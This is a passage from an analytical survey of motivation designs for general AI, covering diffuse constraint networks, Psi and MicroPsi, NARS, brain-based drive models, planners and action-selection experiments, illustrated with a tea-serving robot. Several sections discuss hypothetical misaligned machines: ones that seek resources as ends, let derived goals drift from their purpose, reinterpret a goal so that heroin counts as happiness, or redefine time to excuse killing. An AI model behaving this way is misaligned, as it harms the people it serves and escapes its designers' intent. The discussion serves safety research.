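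### Many constraints against one goal

The safety argument for diffuse motivation depends on having many more than two constraints. Suppose that 1,000 constraints, each with a weight of 1/1,000, bear on whether the robot should shake the father awake. If 900 oppose the act and 100 favour it, the net push is −0.8. If a fault reverses 50 of the 900, the net push is −0.7, and the robot still lets him sleep. More than 400 would have to reverse before it shook him. If each of the 900 had an independent 5% chance of reversing, about 45 would reverse on average, and more than 400 would essentially never do so.

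A robot with a single top goal has no such margin. If a fault reverses "let him rest", the push goes from −1 to +1 in one step, and every subgoal the robot derives from the reversed goal serves the wrong end.

The margin disappears when the constraints share an error. Suppose the robot learned 450 of its constraints from recordings in which any man slumped in a chair had collapsed and needed rousing. All 450 now favour shaking the father, which makes 550 in favour and 450 against. The net push is +0.1, so the robot shakes him. This failure is as likely as a single mistake in choosing the recordings, and adding more constraints from the same recordings does not make it less likely.

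Systems with explicit goals can also have redundancy. An engineer can protect a goal against accidental damage by storing three copies and having the machine follow the majority. But if the engineer worded the goal badly, all three copies will contain the same mistake. Diffuse motivation protects better against that kind of mistake only if its constraints come from sources that go wrong in different ways.

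### Three claims about stability

Loosemore attributes the danger in human motivation to selfish and aggressive modules, which evolved because they helped our ancestors fight their way to the top. He thinks a designer who left these out would get "an altruistic saint", and he makes three claims about how stable its motives would be.

He expects such a machine to develop only ideas that fit its empathy, because it would always settle back towards "a large global attractor", a stable state that it would return to from a wide range of other states. The tea network does this on a small scale. An active "serve now" keeps "keep warm" from starting, and did so even after serving had become the worse choice. This inertia would protect a bad set of motives as well as a good one.

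He also expects the machine to keep its empathy when it redesigns itself. Constraint relaxation gives less support for this claim, because a machine that has replaced its old constraints is no longer bound by them. The machine would have to want to preserve its empathy and be skilled enough to do it. Omohundro expected machines with explicit goals to protect those goals for much the same reason, so this is hardly an advantage of diffuse motivation.

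He thinks a cosmic ray is about as likely to give the machine violent motives as to give a person a working third arm a second later. The arithmetic of the 1,000 constraints supports him if the damage is small and random, but the comparison is exaggerated. A third arm would need a lot of intricate new structure, whereas a helpful machine might become harmful if damage changed something that many of its constraints depend on.

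### Seven billion examples

Besides charging that goal-driven machines would be logically incoherent, Loosemore supports the design by counting seven billion human examples of it and no logic-based general AI. But humans are not pure examples, because they also follow explicit plans when they write shopping lists, use recipes or plan weddings months ahead. In the 1986 work that Loosemore cites, McClelland and colleagues accept that thought has a sequential character over seconds and minutes, and say their models describe what happens inside each step. In some of those models, units stand for goals, with links from goals to subgoals and from subgoals to actions. Rumelhart and colleagues, whom he also cites from 1986, call the idea of a hierarchy of goals "certainly important" for explaining coherent sequences of thought.

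They also explain how a brain that works by relaxation could do logic and mathematics. Few people can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer. They write the numbers in columns, see that 3 times 2 is 6, write the 6, and move on to the next digits. Each step is the kind of pattern matching that a relaxation network does well, and the paper keeps a record of the intermediate results. With practice, people can do some of this in their heads by imagining the paper. On this account, science and engineering depend on explicit symbols that people process one step at a time. The world's seven billion people are therefore evidence for a mixture of the two designs.

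The absence of any generally intelligent goal-stack system by 2014 is also only weak evidence that such a system is impossible. In 1890, every heavier-than-air flier that could stay up under its own power flapped its wings, although powered fixed-wing flight was possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone in 2014 gives a 50% chance that a goal stack can never produce general intelligence, and thinks that if it can, there was only a 5% chance of anyone having managed it by then. The failure was then 95% likely if success is possible and certain if it is not, so it should raise the person's belief in impossibility from 50% to about 51%. If the chance of success by 2014 had been 50%, that belief should rise to about 67%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how soon anyone should have expected success, which Loosemore does not discuss.

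The human examples show that general intelligence can coexist with many conflicting motives, so it does not need a single top goal. They do not support Loosemore's case for safety, because he considers humans unsafe. He thinks a mind with human empathy but without human selfishness and aggression would be safe, but there are no examples of such a mind. Nobody knows whether empathy would develop normally in a mind that had never had any self-interest.

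### Conflict as protection

Loosemore trusts weak motives because they reinforce one another, while the psychologist Mark Muraven sees a benefit in their clashes. In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017), Muraven proposes that a machine should hold many independent goals that all compete for its attention, as he thinks people do. Unlike swarm relaxation, his design has distinct goals, each with its own subgoals, and a control process that picks one and suppresses the others for a time. The choice depends on the value of the outcome and the chance of reaching it, but also on habit, cues in the surroundings and how near the outcome seems.

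The machine then switches goals when it has reached the current one, is making too little progress, or detects something that signals a possible chance to pursue a more important one. Even when all is going well, it gradually tires of suppressing its other goals and eventually switches. Muraven argues that without this fatigue a machine might pursue a goal to excess. Like noise in the tea network, fatigue pushes the machine out of a state it would otherwise stay in.

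The robot that keeps shaking the father's shoulder does so because its goal is that he drinks the tea. If that goal has a strength of 1.0, "let him rest" has a strength of 0.4, and the suppressed goal gains 0.1 every minute, the two are level after six minutes, and soon after that the robot leaves him alone. A robot with only the first goal might never stop. But six minutes is long enough to hurt an old man's shoulder, and fatigue doesn't prevent harm that happens quickly. Muraven also wants fatigue to apply to every task, including good ones, so a robot minding a toddler beside a pond would tire of watching.

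For cases like the pond, Muraven proposes making some goals sacrosanct, so that they override the rest. This brings back the strong constraint and its usual drawback. In his own example, a machine trained too heavily never to hurt a human might be unable to give an injection.

Muraven acknowledges other drawbacks. A machine with conflicting goals is prone to distraction and to giving up, and may be less efficient than a single-minded one. It can also waste effort by undoing its progress towards one goal while it works on another. Because its goals develop through training, each machine might need to be verified separately. Trying to change or remove a goal afterwards would probably make the whole system fail. He presents this as protection against tampering, but it would also make mistakes hard to correct, so Loosemore's plan to leave out the selfish modules would have to succeed from the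 start.

Muraven also says that the machine would be aligned with people from the beginning, because its goals are human ones. But the taxonomy of human motives he recommends as a starting point includes dominance, gaining control and acquiring resources. Omohundro warned that powerful machines would seek resources without regard for anyone's safety, and a machine with Muraven's goals would seek resources as an end in themselves.

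The psychology behind the fatigue is disputed as well. Muraven relied on experiments, some of them his own, in which people who had just exercised self-control did worse on a later task that required it. In 2016 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories had tested this effect on more than 2,000 people and found it was close to zero. A designer could build fatigue into a machine whether or not people have it. But Muraven's paper contains no simulation, so the claim that his machine would be safer rests mostly on the comparison with people.

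### The reception of human-like motivation

Other researchers took the general idea seriously. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed dozens of proposals for making general AI safe and judged human-like architectures and machines that learn human values to be the most promising in the long term. They also note that several competing systems seem to drive human preferences, and that only some of these resemble a utility function. This agrees with Loosemore and Muraven's account of human motivation.

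They were much more doubtful that training alone could give a machine good motives. If designers evolve a machine, or reward it for behaving well, it may pass every test and still act dangerously in a new situation, because the processes behind its good behaviour may differ from those in a person who behaves the same way. They borrowed an example from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A machine might accept that painlessly killing someone who will die within a microsecond anyway is no crime, and then redefine a thousand years as a second. Humans don't have this weakness because they can't reset their own sense of time. Designers who want human-like motives would therefore have to reproduce the human concepts those motives depend on.

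A machine that accurately copied human empathy might also inherit its weaknesses. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite experiments in which people who felt powerful placed less value on those with less power, ignored social norms more and felt less compassion for those who suffered. Loosemore could reply that these reactions come from the modules he would leave out, but the reactions might equally show that human empathy weakens in anyone with enough power. Sotala and Yampolskiy also report that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen doubted that designers could make a machine moral purely by programming an ethical theory into it or purely by letting its morals emerge from simpler mechanisms. Wallach and Allen argued for combining the two.

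## Designs that combine standing drives with explicit goals

Wallach and Allen's mixture concerned morality, but other researchers have proposed a similar one for motivation in general. In most of their designs, standing drives determine what the machine pursues, and explicit goals organise the pursuit. A tea robot of this kind might have drives to please people, keep its battery charged and avoid damage. When the daughter asks for tea, the drive to please people becomes the strongest and the robot adopts the goal of serving tea. It can then fill the kettle and boil the water in order, much as STRIPS would.

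In the Clarion model, created by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, an agent has implicit drives, some for bodily needs and some for social ones, and generates explicit goals from them as situations arise. *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* (Sun, 2009) describes the model.

### Needs and urges in Psi theory

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed a detailed version, which he called Psi theory. In *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The life of Psi"), Dörner, Schaub and Detje describe a simulated steam engine named Psi that drives around an island with 45 places. It needs water for its boiler and oily plants for fuel, and it has to avoid places where falling rocks damage its shell. It also has needs for certainty, competence and affiliation.

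Each need works like a water tank with a target mark. When the level falls below the mark, a component called a motivator adds up the shortfall over time, so its activity depends on how far below the mark the level is and for how long. Dörner and colleagues take the logarithm of the total to limit how fast this activity grows. If the shortfall is one unit at every step, the motivator is only twice as active after 100 steps as after 10.

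Psi has to learn what satisfies a need. After it drinks at a place with a tree, a puddle and some tufts of grass, it links its memory of that place to the thirst motivator, and the place becomes a goal the next time Psi is thirsty. A selector then gives control to one motive at a time. In the simplest version, it multiplies the strength of each need by the expected chance of satisfying it and picks the motive with the highest result.

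Strong needs can also make Psi careless. In one episode, it is thirsty and cannot work out how to reach a watering place it dimly remembers. It starts trying moves without much thought and wanders under a crumbling cliff it already knew to avoid.

### How MicroPsi chooses a motive

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach built on Psi theory in a software architecture named MicroPsi. He set out its motivational system in *A Motivational System for Cognitive AI* (Bach, 2011), a paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). A need produces an urge, which grows with the shortfall, and the agent calculates the strength of each motive as

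strength = urge × (general competence + competence for this goal).

People often summarise this, fairly, as urge times expected success, but the sum in brackets is a rough estimate that can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. Bach includes general competence so that an agent that usually succeeds will still consider a goal it does not yet know how to reach.

An agent that always followed its strongest motive would keep switching whenever two motives were nearly equal. MicroPsi therefore adds a bonus, called the selection threshold, to the motive currently in control. If the threshold is 0.10 and a robot is making tea as its battery runs down, it will switch to recharging only when that motive exceeds the tea-making motive by more than 0.10.

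| Motive | Urge | General competence | Competence for this goal | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Recharge, battery low | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Recharge, battery very low | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

With the bonus, making tea scores 0.35, so the robot keeps making tea when recharging scores 0.30 but switches when recharging reaches 0.40. It switches even though its urge to make tea is still stronger than its urge to recharge, because it is much better at finding its charger than at making tea.

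The bonus then passes to recharging. If the tea motive stays at 0.25, the robot remains on the charger until the strength of recharging falls below 0.15. Without a threshold, it would leave as soon as that strength dropped below 0.25, then return after using a little more battery. The threshold creates a gap of 0.20 between the level at which the robot starts recharging and the level at which it stops. Bach lets the threshold vary with circumstances, which makes the agent more stubborn or more opportunistic. Muraven's fatigue has the opposite effect to the threshold, making the current goal easier to displace as time passes.

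If a motive has a deadline, Bach adds urgency to the urge, and suggests estimating urgency as the time needed divided by the time left. If the tea takes ten minutes and the father must have it with his tablets in twenty, the urgency is 0.5 and the strength of making tea rises to (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.50, so recharging, at 0.40, no longer interrupts it. But the strength keeps rising even after it is too late to make the tea on time. With five minutes left, the urgency is 2 and the strength is 1.25. The rule works only if the robot also lowers its estimate of its competence.

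In Bach's MicroPsi, motives compete, and the one selected becomes an intention, which includes a goal, a plan, a record of the agent's actions so far and a link to the urge behind it. Intentions can have subgoals, so MicroPsi contains something like a goal stack inside a competition between drives. In the terms of belief-desire-intention agents, Bach's motives are desires and the selected ones are intentions. Motives keep competing while the agent pursues an intention, so an agent looking for fuel can stop for water along the way.

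Strong urges also raise the agent's arousal, which reduces the number of features it examines in perception and memory. This saves time, but a robot that badly needs its charger might overlook a foot on the carpet, just as Psi ignored the cliff.

### Derived goals that outlive their purpose

Pei Wang starts from explicit goals instead of drives. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, receives several separately stated goals from its designers and users, some of them vague. *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, explains how NARS turns these into action. If the robot has the goal that the father is contented, and believes that tea makes him contented, it derives the goal that he has tea. Because another goal may oppose this one, the robot adjusts the new goal's desire-value before acting on it. The desire-value measures how desirable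 the outcome is in light of all the goals considered so far. NARS pursues only outcomes with high desire-values, and when two goals conflict, the one with the higher value takes precedence.

Goals in NARS also compete for time and memory. The system never has enough of either for all of them, so work on one goal leaves less for the rest, even when their contents are unrelated. For the same reason, it keeps discarding low-priority goals.

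NARS doesn't bind a derived goal to its parent, so the robot may go on bringing tea after tea has stopped making the father contented, or even when it upsets him. Wang calls this "goal alienation", and researchers have since looked for it in language-model agents. In Yudkowsky's cleanly causal system, the tea would lose its value as soon as the AI learned that it no longer helped. Wang accepts that drift can do harm, but he also thinks it produces much of what people admire in one another. For example, people who paint or do science for its own sake are pursuing what was once a means to something else.

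Wang thinks any general system must work this way. He argues that a general system has to handle problems for which its knowledge and resources are insufficient. With limited resources, it cannot remember how it derived every goal and consult that history each time it acts. With limited knowledge, it cannot be sure that a subgoal will serve its parent, or that a subgoal whose parent has lapsed will never be useful again. Designers could permit only subgoals that the system can prove consistent with its original goals, but Wang says this would produce a conventional computer, which does only what its users literally ask.

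Wang's argument shows that a general system will sometimes pursue the wrong means, but not that it must lose track of what the means were for. Storing a link from each subgoal to its parent takes little memory. Checking the links takes more time, but a machine could do this selectively. Yudkowsky, for example, proposed rechecking the whole chain before any major action. Some drift is unavoidable on Wang's premises, but the designer still has a good deal of control over how much.

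Wang concludes that designers cannot make a machine safe through its original goals alone, because its experience shapes its beliefs, which shape the goals it derives. In his 2012 paper, he agrees with Omohundro that general systems will probably develop the goal of acquiring resources. He replies that people have this goal too and that the remedy is to keep it from becoming dominant. That works only if the machine's other goals stay strong enough to restrain this one, and Wang's account of drift gives no assurance that they will.

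Drift may also protect a machine's values. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, distinguish motivation drift, in which an agent comes to value new things, from representation drift, in which its understanding of the world changes and a fixed goal takes on a new meaning. They discuss a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it, then loses his faith but keeps helping, and suggest that helping had become rewarding in itself. On their reading, Loosemore's diffuse system would be similarly stable because so many of its concepts would have some motivational value. Hard-wiring a machine's goals prevents motivation drift but leaves it more exposed to representation drift. A robot with a fixed goal of making the father happy might learn more about happiness and decide that heroin achieves it better than tea.

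### Drives that teach

In MicroPsi, urges compete directly for control. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that drives in the human brain work mostly by training the rest of it. His post *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (last revised January 2026) assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, to a Learning Subsystem whose outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a Steering Subsystem whose circuits come from the genome. It sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Squirrels and people might have broadly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem could reward burying nuts while a person's rewards social status.

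On this account, innate drives are the root of the reward function, the rule that determines how much reward the brain receives. An explicit goal such as getting out of debt comes from these drives and what the person has learned. The Steering Subsystem contains no concept of debt. It uses its own simple sensory circuits, like the one that makes a mouse run when a dark shape expands overhead. The genome cannot use the mouse's visual cortex for this, because the cortex learns from scratch and it is impossible to predict which of its neurons will come to represent birds.

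When two motives conflict, the brain in Byrnes's model compares thoughts, each of which covers only some aspects of a situation. "Give him his tea while it is hot" and "shake a tired old man awake" might describe the same act, but only the first is appealing. The outcome can therefore depend on which description comes to mind, and a person's preferences can even be circular.

Byrnes uses the model to predict how brain-like AI would turn out. He thinks a general intelligence probably needs some drives, such as curiosity, at least early in its training. He argues that it doesn't need social instincts, because high-functioning sociopaths understand the world well and seem to lack some of them. A developer could also install drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. This weakens the hope that an AI with a human-like architecture would also have human kindness.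 To build Loosemore's "altruistic saint", somebody would have to discover exactly how the social instincts work and then persuade developers to include them.

### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, divide motivation into two phases. During goal selection, the brain weighs the costs and benefits of possible goals. Once it has engaged a goal, progress towards that goal dominates its sense of value, and each sign of progress releases dopamine. They use this to explain why people hesitate over which task to begin and then spend hours on solitaire, or choose a film with care and then sit through a bad one. They think this arrangement makes sense because people should give a chosen course of action a fair trial before reconsidering it. Bratman defended intentions for much the same reason.

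In their account, a drive is not yet a goal. Hunger may lead a person to select the goal of eating, but someone absorbed in another goal can ignore their hunger. An engaged goal has to be concrete, with a clear end, some way of judging progress and a horizon of hours or at most a few days. Goals can be nested and stacked, and a distant one usually affects behaviour through a nearer one. They also argue that reasoning backwards from a goal to suitable actions, as GPS and STRIPS did, is easier than projecting every possible action forwards.

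This design is weak when circumstances change after the robot has chosen a goal. Suppose the father is awake when the robot engages the goal of getting him to drink his tea, but asleep when it returns. His sleep would have counted against the goal during selection. Now the robot may treat it mainly as an obstacle and try another way of getting him to drink before it considers giving up. O'Reilly and colleagues observe that people also change their plans more readily than they abandon their goals, though persistent lack of progress eventually makes them reconsider. In MicroPsi, a motive to let him rest could take over as soon as its strength exceeded that of the tea motive plus the threshold.

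### A conversational design from 2026

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) adapts the Psi tradition to agents that mostly talk. Its agent has needs for competence, reduced uncertainty, affiliation, nurturing and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits). Each need has a target range, so an agent that has given enough care has no reason to give more. The agent picks an abstract action, such as empathising, asking for clarification or staying silent, before it produces any words. An engineer could in principle trace a silence to the needs that led to it.

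A slow path scores each action *a* against all the agent's goals:

Score(*a*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · (Πⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ)^(1/*p*ᵢ) · Πₖ (1 − *D*ᵢₖ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of goal *i*, the *C* terms are the *p*ᵢ considerations in favour of the action, and the *D* terms are objections. The middle factor is a geometric mean, which stops a good result on one consideration from hiding a bad result on another. If two considerations score 0.9 and 0.1, an ordinary average gives 0.5 and the geometric mean gives 0.3. Mikeda and Goertzel intend the last factor to make a strong objection almost enough to rule out the action.

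As written, the formula applies each objection only to the goal under which it appears. For example, an action that serves two goals, each with a weight of 0.5 and a geometric mean of 0.6, scores 0.6 with no objections. A safety objection of 0.95 lowers the score to 0.03 if it appears under both goals, but only to 0.315 if it appears under one. The designer would have to enter safety objections under every goal to make the veto reliable.

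The agent also has a fast path, which responds to the most pressing need with little deliberation. The agent blends the preferences of the two paths, and urgency and arousal shift weight towards the fast one. If the fast path has 80% of the weight and gives an unsafe action a preference of 0.9, the action's blended preference is at least 0.72, whatever preference the slow path gives it. Mikeda and Goertzel guard against this by letting ambiguity and risk shift weight back to the slow path. This protection depends on the agent recognising the risk in time.

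The paper illustrates the design with a meditation companion and a research assistant. When a distressed student opens a session with the companion, the fast path favours empathising, while the slow path favours empathising and then guiding the student's breathing. The blend of the two selects the slow path's option. Both examples are theoretical, and the paper states that the architecture is not yet a complete implemented system.

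### What settles a conflict between two motives

A robot meant both to serve the tea and to let the father sleep needs a way to choose between them when they conflict. A pure stack gives priority to the newest subgoal, while a relaxation network acts on the combined weight of its constraints. Designs that combine standing drives with explicit goals handle the conflict in different ways.

| Design | What settles the conflict | What can reopen it | What researchers have built |
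|---|---|---|---|
| Psi and MicroPsi | The stronger motive wins, with a bonus for the current one | A rival that exceeds the current motive plus the threshold | Simulated agents with a handful of needs |
| NARS | The goal with the higher desire-value wins, if the system has time to process it | New goals or beliefs that change the desire-values | Reasoning programs, some of which control simple games |
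| Byrnes's brain model | The more appealing thought wins | A different way of thinking about the same act | Nothing: it is a theory of the brain |
| O'Reilly and colleagues | Costs and benefits decide before engagement, and the engaged goal dominates afterwards | Success, or a persistent lack of progress | A simulation of the brain areas involved |
| Mikeda and Goertzel | A blend of the most pressing need and a score over all goals | Each new turn of the conversation | Nothing complete: two examples on paper |

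MicroPsi is the easiest of these designs to inspect, because an engineer can read the urge, the two competence estimates and the threshold that produced a decision. In Byrnes's model, the reason for a choice comes from a lifetime of learning, which is harder to inspect even if the person can state the goal they acted on.

Psi has the most direct test. Bach reports that Dörner's group successfully evaluated a version of the model against human performance in a problem-solving game. MicroPsi still had gaps in 2011, including a very simple treatment of social approval, though Bach found that experimenters could sometimes get its agents to act with the prospect of a smile or a frown instead of a more tangible reward or punishment. The simulation by O'Reilly and colleagues shows that their mechanism can work, but not that brains use it. Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse have run a version of NARS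 on small tasks such as the video game Pong. All of these trials used narrow environments, and none compared a combined design with a pure goal stack and a purely diffuse system under the same conditions, as controlled studies of action selection try to do.

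## Whether goal stacks are too brittle: evidence from planners, robots and people

Loosemore's claim that goal stacks are too brittle for general intelligence covers at least four failures. A robot may achieve one subgoal in a way that undoes another. The world may change while the robot is carrying out its plan. The robot may lose its place when it is interrupted. Or its top goal may be too abstract to break into steps, as "look after my father" is. These failures have different causes, so a repair for one may not fix the others.

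### Subgoals that undo one another

In 1973 Gerald Sussman, a doctoral student at MIT, described a three-block puzzle that planners of the time handled badly. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands next to them on the table. A robot can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The robot's two goals are to have A on B and B on C.

A strict goal stack finishes one goal before it starts the next. If the robot pursues "A is on B" first, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. But to get B onto C it must take A off again, which undoes the first goal. If it pursues "B is on C" first, it needs only one move, but A is then at the bottom of the pile and the robot has to remove both B and C to reach it.

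| Goal the robot starts with | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A is on B | C to the table, A onto B, A to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| B is on C | B onto C, B to the table, C to the table, A onto B, A to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Neither: it interleaves the two | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The first two totals assume that the robot rechecks its finished goals and restores any it has undone. Without that check, it would stop with one of the two goals unmet. A robot with a strict stack cannot find the three-move plan, because it would have to start on "A is on B" by moving C, switch to "B is on C" before finishing, and then return to the first goal.

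Wasted moves do little harm with blocks, but a robot can't always undo a mistake. Earl Sacerdoti, a planning researcher at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the example of a robot that has to paint a ladder and a ceiling. If it paints the ladder first, it can't climb up to reach the ceiling.

Sacerdoti's 1975 planner NOAH introduced the repair now called partial-order planning. The planner leaves steps unordered until it finds a reason to put one before another. Later planners of this kind also record when one step supplies a condition that another needs. If a third step would undo that condition before it is used, the planner puts the third step before the first or after the second.

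With the three blocks, the planner needs three moves and finds three constraints on their order, all because the robot can't lift a block with another on top of it. C must go to the table before A moves, because C starts on top of A. C must also go to the table before B goes onto C, and B must go onto C before A goes onto B. Only one order meets all three constraints, and it is the shortest plan.

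This method keeps the explicit goals, preconditions and effects, and an engineer can still look up why each step is there. It drops only the rule that the newest subgoal comes first. The Sussman anomaly is therefore a good argument against strict stack order but not against explicit goals. Many of the fastest planners since about 2000 also use explicit goals without a stack, searching forwards from the current state.

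Planning is still hard with partial-order planning. In 1987 David Chapman, who gave the method its best-known formal treatment, proved that no program can tell, for every problem such a planner might face, whether a solution exists. This limit comes from the problems themselves, so it would also apply to a relaxation network. People cope by settling for plans that are good enough or giving up, and a planner with explicit goals can do the same.

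### A world that changes during execution

The robot Shakey could skip or repeat steps when something unexpected happened, but only by comparing its plan with a model of the room. In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, criticised this reliance on a model. In the usual design, a robot combines all its sensor readings into one central model, uses that model to plan, and only then acts. Brooks proposed layers that each connect sensing directly to action. The lowest layer makes the robot avoid obstacles, the next makes it wander, and another makes it explore. All the layers run all the time, and higher ones can override lower ones.

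Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty soda cans from offices. The layer that found cans drove Herbert up to one but sent no message to the arm. The arm's own program started it reaching when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Herbert worked without a plan, so it had none to revise if somebody took the can away.

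Brooks concluded that a robot needs no central store of goals. Each layer has a purpose built into its wiring, and the overall goal is something observers attribute to the robot. Like Loosemore's approach, this is control without a top goal, but Brooks fixed the priorities between layers in advance, whereas priorities in Loosemore's relaxation network depend on everything else that is active.

In his 1991 reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the philosopher David Kirsh accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity can go on without reasoning. But he argued that concepts are necessary for other activities, including predicting what people will do, preparing for events that are out of sight or in the future, and following a new recipe. Although Herbert could see a can, a household robot can't see that the father has to take his tablets at four o'clock, or that his daughter wants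 him to drink more.

Kirsh's argument shows that a general machine must store representations of absent things, but not that it needs a stack to do so. Around the same time, Maja Matarić, in Brooks's group, built a robot named Toto that stored landmarks as active behaviours in a network and used them to find its way back to places. The goal patterns that Rumelhart and colleagues proposed could hold the daughter's request in a similar way.

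Other engineers kept the planner and put fast reactive control underneath it. In May 1999 a program named Remote Agent ran NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of several days. Controllers gave it broad goals, and it worked out the detailed commands. When they simulated faults, including a camera whose power seemed to be stuck on, it diagnosed them and made a new plan where necessary. It also seized up once, because two of its processes were each waiting for the other. That abrupt failure, in conditions its designers had not foreseen, fits the definition of brittleness, but the cause was a timing error that a program without goals could also have contained.

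### Rival designs in one simulated animal

Robots differ in their sensors, motors and surroundings, so it is hard to tell how much of a robot's success comes from its control system. Toby Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, avoided this problem by testing several control systems on the same simulated animal. The animal, a small male omnivore, must eat and drink, escape from predators, avoid cliffs and wandering herds, keep clean, sleep in its den and find mates. It usually misperceives anything not right next to it. Each control system is scored by the number of times the animal mates in its life. Tyrrell's program supplies the perception, memory for places and basic actions, so the control systems differ mainly in how they choose what to do next.

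None of the designs makes explicit plans. Tyrrell wanted to explain how animals behave, and he set aside traditional planning problems such as making coffee. The hierarchical decision structure is the closest to a goal stack. It picks one need, then one way of meeting it, then one action, and discards the alternatives at each level. The free-flow hierarchy, which Tyrrell developed from the work of the roboticists Kenneth Rosenblatt and David Payton, is the closest to diffuse motivation. Every need passes its preferences all the way down, and the program makes no choice until it compares individual actions.

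Suppose an animal has a hazard to its north and food to its west. The hierarchical decision structure picks "avoid the hazard" as the most urgent need and sends the animal south. The free-flow hierarchy sends it west, away from the hazard and towards the food.

| Design | How it chooses | Average score over four worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy | Combines the preferences of all needs for each action | 8.31 |
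| Drives | Gives control to the strongest need | 6.23 |
| Hierarchical decision structure | Picks one option at each level | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's hydraulic model | Lets each urge build up like water and drain when the animal acts on it | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | Spreads activation between linked actions | 0.25 |

Each average comes from 6,600 runs. Tyrrell warns that the tests involve some arbitrary choices, so the small gap between drives and the hierarchical decision structure means little. The gap between these two and the free-flow hierarchy is much larger, and he attributes it partly to compromises like the move west.

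But the first version of the free-flow hierarchy scored zero. Almost every need gave some support to moving, and the program added these preferences up, so the animal kept walking and never ate, drank or mated. Tyrrell fixed this by penalising actions whose benefits were distant or uncertain and by changing how the program combined preferences. Many weak motives can therefore produce sensible behaviour, but only if the designer combines them well. Maes's network, which also spread control widely, did worst of all.

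The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* (2000), tested a rival system named Edmund in the same worlds. She accepted that an animal must react quickly, but doubted that it had to consider all its needs before every action. Edmund has a ranked list of drives, with fleeing above mating and mating above feeding. On every cycle it attends to the highest triggered drive, so it ignores nearby food while courting a mate. To carry out a drive, it uses short fixed sequences of steps, or ranked lists from which it runs the highest step it can.

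Bryson used Tyrrell's own code for the free-flow hierarchy and also tried both designs in versions of the worlds with much less food.

| World | Edmund, normal food | Free-flow, normal food | Edmund, scarce food | Free-flow, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
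| Altered movement and energy use | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With a normal food supply, Edmund did significantly better than the free-flow hierarchy in three worlds and significantly worse in the fourth. Its overall lead, about 8.5 to 8.3, was not statistically significant. When food was scarce, its lead in the first three worlds grew much larger. Edmund was also far simpler, with 26 thresholds to set, most of them at one of four standard values, while the free-flow hierarchy had 264 weights. Bryson thinks simplicity matters because finding a workable design is the main obstacle to building intelligent agents.

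Some of Edmund's advantage may come from tuning. Its score was about 65% of the free-flow hierarchy's before Bryson watched the animal step by step and corrected its mistakes. She then ran 4,400 trials with random values for six thresholds and kept the best set, which raised the average score by 25%. Tyrrell had also revised his design several times, so both sets of scores partly measure the designers' effort and skill.

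These results undermine the claim that a machine must weigh all its motives at once to cope with a fast-changing world. They give less support to goal stacks, because Bryson deliberately prevented a stack from building up. When one of Edmund's lists hands control to a step, the step replaces the list. When the step ends, Edmund goes back to the top of that drive and decides again. A tea robot built this way would fill the kettle and then check the whole task afresh, starting with whether the father already had tea, so it would cope well if the daughter had made him a cup in the meantime. However, its designer would have to provide a trigger for each step, and neither Tyrrell nor Bryson tested a planner that could put together a new sequence itself.

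### Losing one's place

Unlike a computer, a person can't store a stack of goals for years without forgetting some of them. This matters here because psychologists used goal stacks to explain human problem solving, and because people are Loosemore's example of general intelligence.

Much of the evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a set of discs of different sizes. The player must move the discs to their target pegs one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose four discs are on the left peg and the largest belongs on the right. The three smaller discs are in the way, so the player needs to get the largest of these to the middle peg. That requires moving the next largest to the right peg, which requires moving the smallest to the middle. A stack seems ideal for this because it returns each suspended goal exactly when the player needs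 it.

ACT-R, Anderson's model of the mind, had a built-in stack of this kind, which kept every goal perfectly and in order. *Interrupting Problem Solving*, a paper on people interrupted partway through a puzzle, explains that with such a stack, a suspended goal should come back instantly and without error. As early as 1998, Anderson and his colleague Christian Lebiere admitted to "not being particularly sanguine about this feature".

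Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton tried doing without it. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, switched off ACT-R's stack and made the program store goals as ordinary memories. In their model, the most active goal in memory directs behaviour, and its activation is

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*),

where *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and *T* is the time in seconds since they formed it. While people concentrate on a goal, they can retrieve it about ten times a second, so its activation rises quickly. When they turn to something else, it decays.

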